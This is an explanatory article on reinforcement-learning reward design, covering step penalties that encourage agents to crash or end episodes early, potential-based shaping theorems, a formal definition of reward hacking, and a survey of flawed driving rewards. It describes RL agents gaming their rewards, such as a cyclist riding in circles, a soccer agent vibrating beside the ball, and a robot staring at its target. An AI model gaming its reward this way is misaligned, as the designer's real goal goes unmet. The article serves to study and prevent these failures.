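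The death penalty can be smaller if the agent has a safe way to finish. If it can reach its goal in 20 steps, the discounted penalties for staying alive total only 18, so a death penalty of 19 is enough. But early in training the agent doesn't know how to reach the goal, so the total is still effectively 100. Raising γ to 0.999 widens the gap, because the trained agent then needs a death penalty of about 20 and the untrained one needs 1,000.

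The documentation of a small driving project, *reward redesign*, describes a car that learned to crash early. The car received about −0.5 per step over episodes of 5,000 steps, roughly −2,500 in total, while the penalty for a collision was only 1. The documentation concludes that no fixed collision penalty can robustly fix this, which is a little too strong. If the per-step penalty stays near 0.5, any collision penalty above 2,500 removes the incentive to crash, and at γ = 0.99 one above 50 is enough. The documentation is right, though, that the necessary penalty changes with the episode length and the scale of the rewards. Penalties in the thousands also cause the training problems described earlier.

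### A grid with a good exit and a bad one

A small example in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* shows an agent both waiting and ending the episode early. The grid has four columns and three rows, with one blocked cell in the second column of the middle row. The top right cell is an exit worth 1, and the cell directly below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If the agent bumps into a wall, it stays where it is. Every step gives a reward of r, and rewards are not discounted.

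Solving the grid for different values of r gives these thresholds:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits forever |
| −0.022 to 0 | Take no chance at all of slipping into the bad exit |
| Below −0.045 | From the third cell of the bottom row, take the short way past the bad exit instead of going round |
| Below −0.453 | From the corner beneath the bad exit, walk straight into it |
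| Below −1.650 | From every cell, head for the nearest exit, good or bad |

When the penalty per step is small enough, the agent acts cautiously. In the bottom right corner, it pushes against the bottom wall until it happens to slip left, which takes ten tries on average. Any other move would risk a slip into the bad exit, and the expected loss from that risk is larger than the penalty for ten steps.

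The last two thresholds differ because the two cells are at different distances from the good exit. The safe route from the corner is long, so a step penalty of 0.453 is enough to make the agent prefer the bad exit. The cell to the left of the bad exit is only two moves from the good one, so the step penalty there has to exceed 1.65. A designer who checks the policy only from cells near the goal could miss the problem.

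### Why zero is a special number

The agents in these examples respond to the sign of their rewards because the end of a run counts as zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves this for AIXI, an idealised agent that could learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards. In AIXI's model, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of death. For an agent that maximises its rewards, death is then equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

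Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that already knows its environment.

1. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death.
2. If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

Certain death has a value of exactly 0. When rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome because some other action has a value above 0 (Martin and colleagues exclude situations where every action is worth nothing). If rewards are negative, between −1 and 0, every other action has a value below 0, so death is the best outcome.

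These theorems cover only certain death, but the table of hazards above shows that the point also holds for a risk of death. With a constant penalty per step and no penalty for dying, even a 1% hazard halves the agent's expected total penalty.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk. Ending an episode early can harm others as well, since a car that does so by crashing may hit somebody.

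Surviving also lowers an agent's estimate of the hazard, as in the earlier example of hyperbolic discounting. Martin and colleagues prove that the longer an AIXI agent with a single life survives, the closer its estimate of the danger in its own course of action gets to zero, even if the danger is real, because it can never observe its own death. Most agents in practice avoid this bias because their designers restart them after each crash and keep the crash in the data.

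### Shifting every reward by a constant

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Adding the same number can. If a designer adds k to every reward, a run of n steps gains

k·(1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ)

or k·n without discounting. Long runs gain more than short ones when k is positive and lose more when it is negative.

Knox's condition for a shift to be harmless is that all possible runs from any given state have the same length. Tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but tasks with a goal or a failure state normally don't.

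Suppose a drone is one step from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.99 and no other rewards. It flies in. If we add 0.02 (2% of the goal reward) to every reward, the drone hovers instead. Hovering outside forever is now worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while flying in is worth 1.02.

The waiting and the crashing come down to one condition. If carrying on pays k per step, the designer needs

value of failing < k/(1 − γ) < value of reaching the goal

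With a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the middle term is −100. A goal reward of 0 is then enough, but the penalty for failing must be greater than 100. With a reward of 0.05 per step and the same γ, the middle term is 5. Failing then needs no penalty, but the goal reward must be greater than 5.

To shift the rewards by k safely, a designer can also add k/(1 − γ) to the reward for every kind of ending. This treats the end of a run as a state that gives a reward of k at every step forever. In Martin and colleagues' setting, the equivalent is to give death an explicit reward and shift it along with the others.

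The software also has to distinguish a run that has really ended from one that was cut off, for example by a time limit. Knox recommends counting future value as zero after a real ending, and including the estimated value of the final state when a run is cut off. If the program treats a time limit as a real ending, an agent with negative rewards learns that the penalties stop there. The driving project deliberately tried the opposite mistake, recording collisions as time-outs so that the algorithm would add an estimate of the penalties still to come and crashing would no longer let the agent avoid them.

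### The wolf that hit the boulder

The best-known story of an agent ending its own episode comes from a student-style game of wolves and sheep. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a boulder and lost 0.1 for every second that passed. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the boulder. The story spread widely on the Chinese internet, where many readers saw their own working lives in it.

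The numbers make this plausible, because a wolf that chases for more than ten seconds and catches nothing loses more than it would by hitting the boulder. If a chase takes 20 seconds whether or not it succeeds, chasing is better than hitting the boulder only when the chance of a catch is above 10%, and a wolf early in training may well have a lower chance than that.

But one of the game's designers blamed too little training, and with more of it the wolves learned to catch sheep. So hitting the boulder was the best choice only for a wolf that couldn't hunt. Retellings that say the wolf would rather die usually leave out this later result. The sourcing is also thin, because the ChinAI newsletter summarises a Chinese news article that draws on the designer's own video and social media posts.

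A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, is even harder to interpret. It describes training a home-made robot dog in simulation. The average reward rose from very low to around zero, while the average episode shrank to almost nothing because the robot thrashed its legs and immediately touched the ground. An agent that had learned to end episodes early to avoid penalties would produce these curves. A badly modelled robot that falls over whatever it does might produce them too, since an episode with almost no steps accumulates almost no penalties.

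Anecdotes like these can prove that a failure is possible and suggest where to look for a cause, but they can't show how common it is, because people mostly share the strange failures. Identifying the cause requires changing one thing and training again. For example, the wolf's designers could have raised the boulder penalty from 1 to 50, and the robot's owner could have added a large penalty for falling. The crowd experiment is much stronger evidence because Kwiatkowski and colleagues changed γ and kept the reward the same.

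### Keeping every reward positive

Many robot designers keep agents from ending episodes early by never making rewards negative. In *Learning Time-optimized Path Tracking with or without Sensory Feedback* (2022), an episode ends early if a humanoid robot falls over or a ball rolls off the plate it is balancing. Since no reward is negative, an early ending can only lower the total, and the network learns to avoid it. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplies a survival reward of 1 by an efficiency score between 0 and 1, so a wasteful step earns less than an efficient one but still more than falling.

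Others keep the penalties but clip the total reward. The training code documented in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* has an option, on by default, to use only positive rewards. This is usually done by adding up all the terms for a step and replacing a negative total with zero. A robot then gains nothing by falling over early. But totals of −0.3 and −3 both become zero, so the penalties stop guiding the robot when it is doing badly.

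Methods that shrink future rewards after a violation, such as that of Chane-Sane and colleagues, also fail when rewards are negative. Suppose the reward is −1 at every step, γ is 0.99, and each violation removes a quarter of the remaining rewards. Committing a violation at every step then raises the robot's discounted total from −100 to −2.9.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses this method to train a four-legged robot with an arm, and deals with the problem by turning its penalties into rewards of the form

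e^(−ψ/μ)

where ψ is the quantity the robot should keep small and μ sets the steepness. The reward is 1 when ψ is zero and approaches 0 as ψ grows. A penalty of −(1 − e^(−ψ/μ)) would have the same slope everywhere. The two formulas differ by exactly 1 per step, and at γ = 0.99 that difference adds up to 100 over an endless run.

Positive rewards suit tasks where only failure ends the run, such as walking or balancing. When reaching the goal also ends the run, they encourage the agent to put off finishing. An agent can also collect them by holding a pose. *Sight Over Site* (2025) gave an inspection robot a reward for facing its target, and the robot exploited it by standing still and looking at the target.

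## When does shaping leave the intended behaviour unchanged?

The inspection robot exploited a reward that its designers had meant only as guidance. A simulated cyclist did much the same in the 1990s. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning rewards on one half of each circle and losing nothing on the other. (Some later accounts have it circling the goal.)

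Murphy's soccer example also has a real counterpart. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer-playing agent for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

Both problems go away if, whenever the agent undoes its progress, it loses exactly the reward it earned for that progress. The cyclist then gains nothing from riding in a full circle, and the footballer gives back the reward for winning the ball whenever it loses the ball.

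Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a corridor of four cells that leads to a goal worth 100. Every other move has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent can gain 1 per round trip indefinitely. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

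### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this fix into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential-based shaping. It leaves the best policy unchanged for any choice of Φ, even a poor one, and the proof is short.

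1. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to (γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …
2. The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every later potential cancels in the same way.
3. After T steps, only −Φ(s₀) + γ^T·Φ(s_T) remains. The second term is zero if the run has ended in a state with zero potential. If the run goes on forever, the term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.
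4. The shaping therefore changes the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

The agent can't influence the state it is already in, so every policy's expected return from that state shifts by the same amount. This leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which is useful because training seldom finds the exact optimum.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in an environment the designer knows, and many published reward functions include shaping terms that aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

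The earlier rule for shifting every reward by k is a special case. If every state except the terminal states has a potential of −k/(1 − γ), shaping adds k to the reward for each ordinary step and k/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last step.

### A potential for danger

Suppose a drone's designer sets Φ to −10 in every state beside a hazard and to 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99.

| Move | Calculation | Shaping reward |
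|---|---|---|
| From a clear state to one beside the hazard | 0.99·(−10) − 0 | −9.9 |
| Staying beside the hazard | 0.99·(−10) + 10 | +0.1 |
| From beside the hazard to a clear state | 0.99·0 + 10 | +10 |

The middle row looks like a mistake, because the drone earns 0.1 for every further step it spends next to the hazard. But if it goes in and stays forever, the total is

−9.9 + 0.1·(0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = −9.9 + 9.9 = 0

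If it stays for one extra step and then leaves, the total is −9.9 + 0.099 + 9.801, which is also 0.

A terminal state must have zero potential, so a drone that crashes into the hazard from the state beside it receives +10 from the shaping. This only returns what the drone lost on the way in. A designer who dislikes rewarding a crash might set the crash state's potential to −10 as well. The drone then receives 0.1 on crashing instead of 10, which changes the task in the same way as adding a failure penalty of 9.9, though that may be a good idea.

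(Klassen's corridor breaks the rule about terminal states without doing any harm, since its goal has a potential of 9. There is no discounting and every run ends at that one goal, so the extra 9 is the same for all of them.)

The γ in the shaping formula also has to match the γ that the learning algorithm uses, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out. If the formula contains some other value g, the difference amounts to an extra reward of

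(g − γ)·Φ(s′)

at every step. Suppose an engineer raises the algorithm's γ from 0.95 to 0.99 and forgets the copy in the shaping code. Beside the hazard, (0.95 − 0.99)·(−10) is +0.4, so the drone now gains 0.4 for every step it spends there. Moving in and staying forever is worth 40. The opposite mistake is milder here. With g = 1 and γ = 0.99, the drone receives a plain danger penalty of 0.1 per step.

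### Potentials that change over time

A designer may want to change the potentials during training, or to make them fade as a run goes on. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee still holds if the program uses each state's potential at the time the agent visited it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is when it arrived in s′. The terms cancel as before, leaving −Φ(s₀, t₀).

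The shaping formula must use each state's potential at the time the drone was in that state. Suppose the danger potential drops from −10 to −20 while the drone is beside the hazard, and the drone leaves one step later. With the correct formula, it receives −9.9 on entering, −9.8 when the potential changes, and +20 on leaving, for a discounted total of 0. If the program takes both potentials from the latest table, the middle reward becomes +0.2 and the discounted total rises to 9.9.

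This version of the theorem also covers a danger signal that decays with time. When this signal was a plain penalty, the robot in the earlier example did best to wait before crossing. If the designer uses −10·e^(−t/50) as a potential instead, the shaping total is the same no matter when the robot crosses, so the robot no longer gains by waiting.

Devlin and Kudenko tested their result on a maze where the quickest route takes 41 steps. They gave each state a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another version, the random potential tended to increase with distance from the goal, so the shaping encouraged the agent to move away from it. Across 100 repetitions of each experiment, the agents still learned the 41-step route, though they took longer to learn it than agents without shaping.

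### Why this kind of shaping can't make an agent safe

A plain danger penalty can change which policy is best because the agent gets no offsetting reward when it leaves the danger. Suppose a drone gets a reward of 100 for reaching its goal, γ is 0.99, and the drone never crashes. One route takes 10 steps, five of them beside a hazard, and the other takes 30 steps away from the hazard. Without a penalty, the short route is worth 90.4 and the long one 74.0. A penalty of 10 on each of the five hazardous steps (the third to the seventh) lowers the short route's value to 42.9, so the drone takes the long one. Any penalty above about 3.5 per step would have the same effect, whereas a danger potential of any size would leave the drone on the short route.

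Here the potential gives the better result, because the detour wastes 20 steps to avoid a harmless wall. But by the same theorem, a potential also leaves bad policies unchanged. In the earlier choice between a short, risky route and a long, safe one, an agent with γ = 0.95 takes the short one if crashing carries no penalty. If the designer then adds a danger potential of −10 or −1,000 in front of the hazard, the trained agent still takes the short route and crashes one time in ten.

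If the task reward makes an unsafe policy the best one, potential-based shaping cannot fix it. A real preference for safety belongs in the task reward, usually as a large enough penalty for failure. A danger penalty can belong there too if closeness is harmful even without a crash. For example, pedestrians may dislike a drone flying a metre from their heads even if it never hits anybody. The designer should then set the penalty according to how much delay a metre of clearance is worth, and has to deal with the problems of distance-based penalties described earlier.

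### What shaping can still change

The theorem compares finished policies and cannot be used to predict which one the agent will find, or how many drones it will wreck during training. These may matter more than the theoretical optimum to a designer who trains on real hardware or has to stop after a fixed number of steps.

Many algorithms estimate how much future reward each action will bring in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that an agent with shaping updates these estimates in the same way as an agent without shaping whose estimates start out higher by Φ(s). A danger potential of −10 is thus a pessimistic first guess about the states beside the hazard. After entering one of these states once, even without crashing, the agent has a low estimate for that move and will usually choose another. With more experience,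 the effect of the first guess fades, leaving only what the task reward implies.

(Wiewiora's equivalence holds only when the potentials stay fixed. Devlin and Kudenko showed that no set of starting estimates can reproduce a potential that changes during training.)

The ideal potential is the best return the agent could achieve from each state. After shaping with it, the best action has an expected value of zero and every worse action shows an immediate loss, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead. Nobody knows those values before training, but a rough estimate can still speed up learning. Klassen describes one of the 1999 paper's experiments, in which an agent crosses a grid where 80% of its moves go as intended. The potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this kind can shorten learning substantially. By the same reasoning,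 the right danger potential is the future reward the agent stands to lose by being near the hazard, not a round number like −10.

A poor guess slows learning, as the random potentials did in the maze. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase the benefit. At γ = 0.99, adding 10 to the potential of every non-terminal state lowers the reward for each step between such states by 0.1. The ranking of policies stays the same, but actions the agent has already tried look a little worse than untried ones, which can make it explore more.

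Shaping can also change the final behaviour when several agents learn at once. It preserves the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested a game in which the first of two agents could choose a safe outcome worth 5 to each of them. Otherwise both had to pick an action, and they received 10 if the actions matched and −10 if they didn't. Without shaping, the pairs learned to coordinate for the reward of 10 less than 10% of the time. With random potentials they did so more often because they explored more.

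*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but it was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping terms and therefore easier to tune. One would expect this from the theorem, since doubling a potential, unlike doubling an ordinary penalty, does not change the task.

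Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal's crowd robot did better with a potential-based distance term than without one, and the term may have helped it learn. If the term met the theorem's conditions, it did not change the best policy, so any real improvement must have come from learning a better policy in the available time.

### When a proxy is hackable

Potential-based shaping can't turn the agent against the designer's goal, because it never reverses the order of two policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use such reversals to define when a proxy is open to exploitation. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

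J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, a change of policy can improve the proxy score but make the true result worse. The drone's two routes meet this definition because switching from the short route to the detour raises the score with the plain danger penalty from 42.9 to 74.0 but lowers the true reward from 90.4 to 74.0.

Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and omits only the kitchen never ranks one combination above another that the owner prefers.

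That second result holds only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose policy A always cleans only the attic, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy scores A at 1 and B at 0.9, but the owner values A at 1 and B at 1.9, so the proxy that omits only the kitchen is also hackable once random policies are allowed.

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards unhackable if a policy change that raises the return under one never lowers it under the other. They prove that, when random policies are included, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy reward does not avoid the problem. Since most agents choose actions partly at random while they learn, the result applies to ordinary training. Potential-based shaping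 meets the condition because the shaped and unshaped rewards rank policies identically. A plain danger penalty meets it only if it never changes the ranking.

This standard is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single reversal between two absurd policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no learning algorithm would ever find them. The definition also counts reversals in which the proxy gives an excellent policy a low score, although an agent that maximises the proxy is unlikely to discover that policy. A hackable proxy can cause harm, but how likely or serious that harm is depends on the environment and the training.

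### Rewarding a means as an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which a small error in the reward produces the worst possible result.

1. In the common state the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
2. The next state is a means to the goal. It costs 1 per step, and the agent can either stay there or move on.
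3. The goal pays a large reward M once, and the agent then returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. The right policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

Suppose the designer encourages the agent to reach the middle state by changing its reward from −1 to +1, only a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under the new reward, an agent that keeps moving scores 21 per cycle, or about 0.21 per step. Stopping in the middle state scores 1 per step, so the agent stops there forever. Under the true reward it loses 1 per step, which is the worst any policy can do.

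Even a reward of +0.2 in the middle state, 1% of the goal reward, would trap the agent. The size of the mistaken reward matters less than how often the agent can collect it. A reward of +1 would not mislead the agent if the wait in the common state were shorter. For M = 20, this reward misleads the agent only when ε is below 1/19.

Marklund and colleagues describe the error as mixing up reward and value. A state's value is how much future reward it leads to, compared with the average. In this example, the middle state is worth 18.6 more than the common state, even though being there carries a penalty of 1, because the goal is only one step away. If the designer's reward is a blend of the true reward and the value, just over 6% value is enough here to make the agent stop in the middle. They prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce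 the same failure.

The same information does no harm when used as a potential. If the designer rewards changes in value, without discounting, the agent gains 18.6 on reaching the middle state and another 1.2 on reaching the goal, then loses 19.8 on returning to the common state. The agent moves on from the middle state because staying there earns no shaping reward and it still loses 1 per step.

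The proof covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. They expect a similar problem wherever the agent can reach the rewarding states only rarely but can stay in a state that gives no reward itself and is useful for reaching them. In one of their examples, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, and the game ends once the agent completes the level. In an earlier study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a reward learned from human judgements stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

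Learned rewards are prone to this because people judge a short clip partly by where it seems to lead, while standard methods assume they judge only the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same state this way, then with enough data the learned reward is the value plus a constant. Longer clips give a blend of reward and value. The designer of a hand-written reward usually knows which terms describe means and can turn those into potentials. With a learned reward, the designer would first have to separate means from ends, because the reward combines them in one number.

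## How often do hand-written reward functions favour the wrong behaviour?

Researchers usually publish their reward functions, so a reader can check which behaviour a reward favours without training an agent. In Knox's example, a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for crashing. A car that drives four steps and crashes on the fifth gets a return of 4 − 1 = 3, while a car that stays parked gets 0. The reward therefore favours driving and crashing over staying parked.

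A collision penalty above 4 would outweigh the progress reward, but only for a drive of that length. The car receives the progress reward at every step and the penalty only once, so a crash after forty steps would need a penalty above 40.

### Nineteen papers on learned driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied this kind of check to published work. They took every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find in the top robotics and machine-learning venues (13 papers) and added six from specialist driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 to reconstruct in full, which usually meant writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers gave all of the reward, the discount factor, the step length and the conditions for ending a run.

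Their eight checks look for these problems:

1. shaping that may change the best policy
2. a ranking of drives that people would reject
3. too much tolerance for risk
4. loopholes that an agent can learn to exploit
5. outcomes missing from the reward
6. outcomes counted twice
7. design by trial and error
8. an incomplete description of the task

Knox and colleagues treat the first five as faults and the last three as warnings.

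Thirteen of the 19 rewards included shaping, and two more arguably did. Designers rewarded cars for overtaking or for keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes, for not steering straight and, in one case, for having the turn signal on. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten reconstructed rewards included shaping, and none of those eight papers separated it from the task reward or used a safe form such as potential-based shaping.

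### A crash halfway or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that never moves. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car to a drive that is sure to crash. Nine of the ten reconstructed rewards allow the comparison, since collisions seem to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine give the crashing drive the higher return.

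The table gives the undiscounted returns, with v as the speed at impact in metres per second.

| Task | Penalty for the collision itself | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, CARLA simulator | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City streets, following commands | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City streets, following a computed path | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City streets, two-level planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
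| Roundabout | 10 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Driving through a crowd | 1,000·(v² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing a junction | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(For the crowd task, the paper prints −515.71 for the crash. This looks like a slip, because the formula gives −2,342 and the later results fit only that figure.)

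Most of the failures work like the toy calculation. In the task with commands, a car at 60 kilometres per hour earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so 0.17 seconds of driving offsets the collision penalty of 100 points. On the roundabout, the highway and the computed path, offsetting the penalty takes between 0.1 and 0.33 seconds. The racing game is a special case, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

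The two-level planner fails for a different reason. Its per-step penalties create an incentive to end the episode early. A parked car loses about 17 points a second for being slower than its target speed. The other terms, mainly a reward for keeping away from other vehicles, reduce the loss to about 10 points a second for six minutes. A car that crashed at once would lose about 50 points in total. The collision penalty would have to exceed 3,900 before the halfway crash scored worse than parking.

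The seven reward functions that fail this check are the only ones in the table that include shaping. Nine cases are too few to establish a cause, but it may be that these functions reward the car at every step for driving well, and the total soon exceeds a single penalty. The two that pass have only small penalties per step, a large penalty for a collision and, at the junction, a reward for arriving.

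Returns like these depend on assumptions about speed and distance. When a paper didn't give the length of a drive, Knox and colleagues usually assumed one kilometre. A shorter drive would rarely change the ranking, since most of these cars gain enough reward in under a second to offset the collision penalty.

### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward function can score a crash lower than staying parked and still favour driving when crashes are far too likely. Knox and colleagues measure this with an indifference point, the chance of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. The method has four steps.

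1. Take three drives that everyone ranks the same way: crashing is worst, parking is in the middle and arriving is best.
2. Calculate the return G of each.
3. Find the probability p of arriving at which G(park) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash).
4. Convert p to a distance. At this point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips per crash and also drives half of the trip that ends in the crash, so it covers p/(1 − p) + 0.5 trip lengths per collision.

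The junction reward, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018, is the simplest to work through. The car loses 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds. Arriving is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and crashing halfway is worth −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit gets −1. So

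p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

The car makes about five successful crossings per crash, or one crash every 0.11 kilometres. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often than that should drive.

The crowd reward is the most cautious of the nine, with an indifference point of one collision per 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues compared this with police-reported collisions in the United States, estimating the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 as 37 times the sober rate. A car at the indifference point would crash about 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers. These ratios imply roughly one collision per 2,000 kilometres for the drunk teenagers and one per 75,000 kilometres for sober ones.

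The comparison is rough because twenty metres of junction are more dangerous than twenty metres of average road, and the police never hear about many minor collisions. But neither problem is likely to explain a factor of 2,000, let alone the factor of about 18,000 for the junction reward.

The junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to match the drunk teenagers, and almost 7 million to match the sober ones. Penalties that large cause the training problems described earlier, which is probably why designers choose numbers like 10. Knox and colleagues consider this defence and reply that the reward should reflect how much risk is acceptable on the road, which doesn't depend on how well the agent currently drives.

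The time limit also affects the result. Where something blocked the car's view, Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20. The total penalty for waiting is then 3 instead of 1, and p falls to 0.65, or fewer than two successful crossings per crash. So without discounting, the reward makes riskier crossings worthwhile when the car's view is blocked. With γ = 0.99, which they used in training, the total step penalty can't exceed 1, and p is 0.87 with the short limit and 0.84 with the long one.

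### What the rankings say about trained cars

Arriving has the highest return in all nine tasks, so a car that can drive safely gains nothing by crashing, even under the seven rewards that fail the check. The ranking of crashing and parking matters when the car can't drive safely, for instance in heavy snow. A person might then stay at home, but under those seven rewards, setting off has a higher return than staying parked, even if the car is certain to crash halfway.

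The survey is about rewards, and the cars in these papers may have behaved better or worse than their rewards imply. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the published driving results, and suspect that the designers had already noticed and removed any. A milder case did appear in the racing game, where cars kept to the middle of the track because they were rewarded for it, even when a different line was faster.

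Training also used discounting, which the survey leaves out. The task with commands had γ = 0.9 and ten decisions a second, so a collision ten seconds ahead had almost no weight. When a car trained this way crashes, the cause could be the reward, the discount or poor learning. Most of the papers with shaping don't help readers tell which, because they report measures such as success rates but not the return.

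### Newer driving rewards

The surveyed papers date from 2017 to 2020, but the same calculation reveals similar problems in later rewards. The 2024 reward by Hu, Yan and colleagues, which includes an exponential penalty on time headway, gives 1.5 per step at the speed limit and subtracts 20 for a collision. On an empty road, a car receives 21 in 14 steps, so driving that long and then crashing scores higher than staying parked. The crowd-navigation reward described earlier does rank a crash below standing still, but at its indifference point of 0.2, a policy with four collisions for every arrival scores the same as standing still. These two examples show that the problem continued after the surveyed papers, but not how common it now is.

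Recent reviews criticise driving rewards on other grounds. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the safety terms in earlier work are too simple for real traffic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many terms make a reward harder to tune, send the agent conflicting signals and obscure the main goal. A designer who follows the first criticism can easily run into the second. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* sorts terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and sets aside those that exist only to help the agent learn. A reward can have a sensible term in every category and still rank a crash above safe driving, because the ranking depends on the weights and on how often the car collects each term.

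### Design by trial and error

Eight of the surveyed teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it, adjusted the reward and trained again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts about their most recent reward function, and 92% had designed it this way.

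Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people write reward functions. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had used reinforcement learning in research, worked on its methods or passed an in-depth course on it. More than half were PhD students and seven were undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for those who trained the ten best agents.

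The task, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

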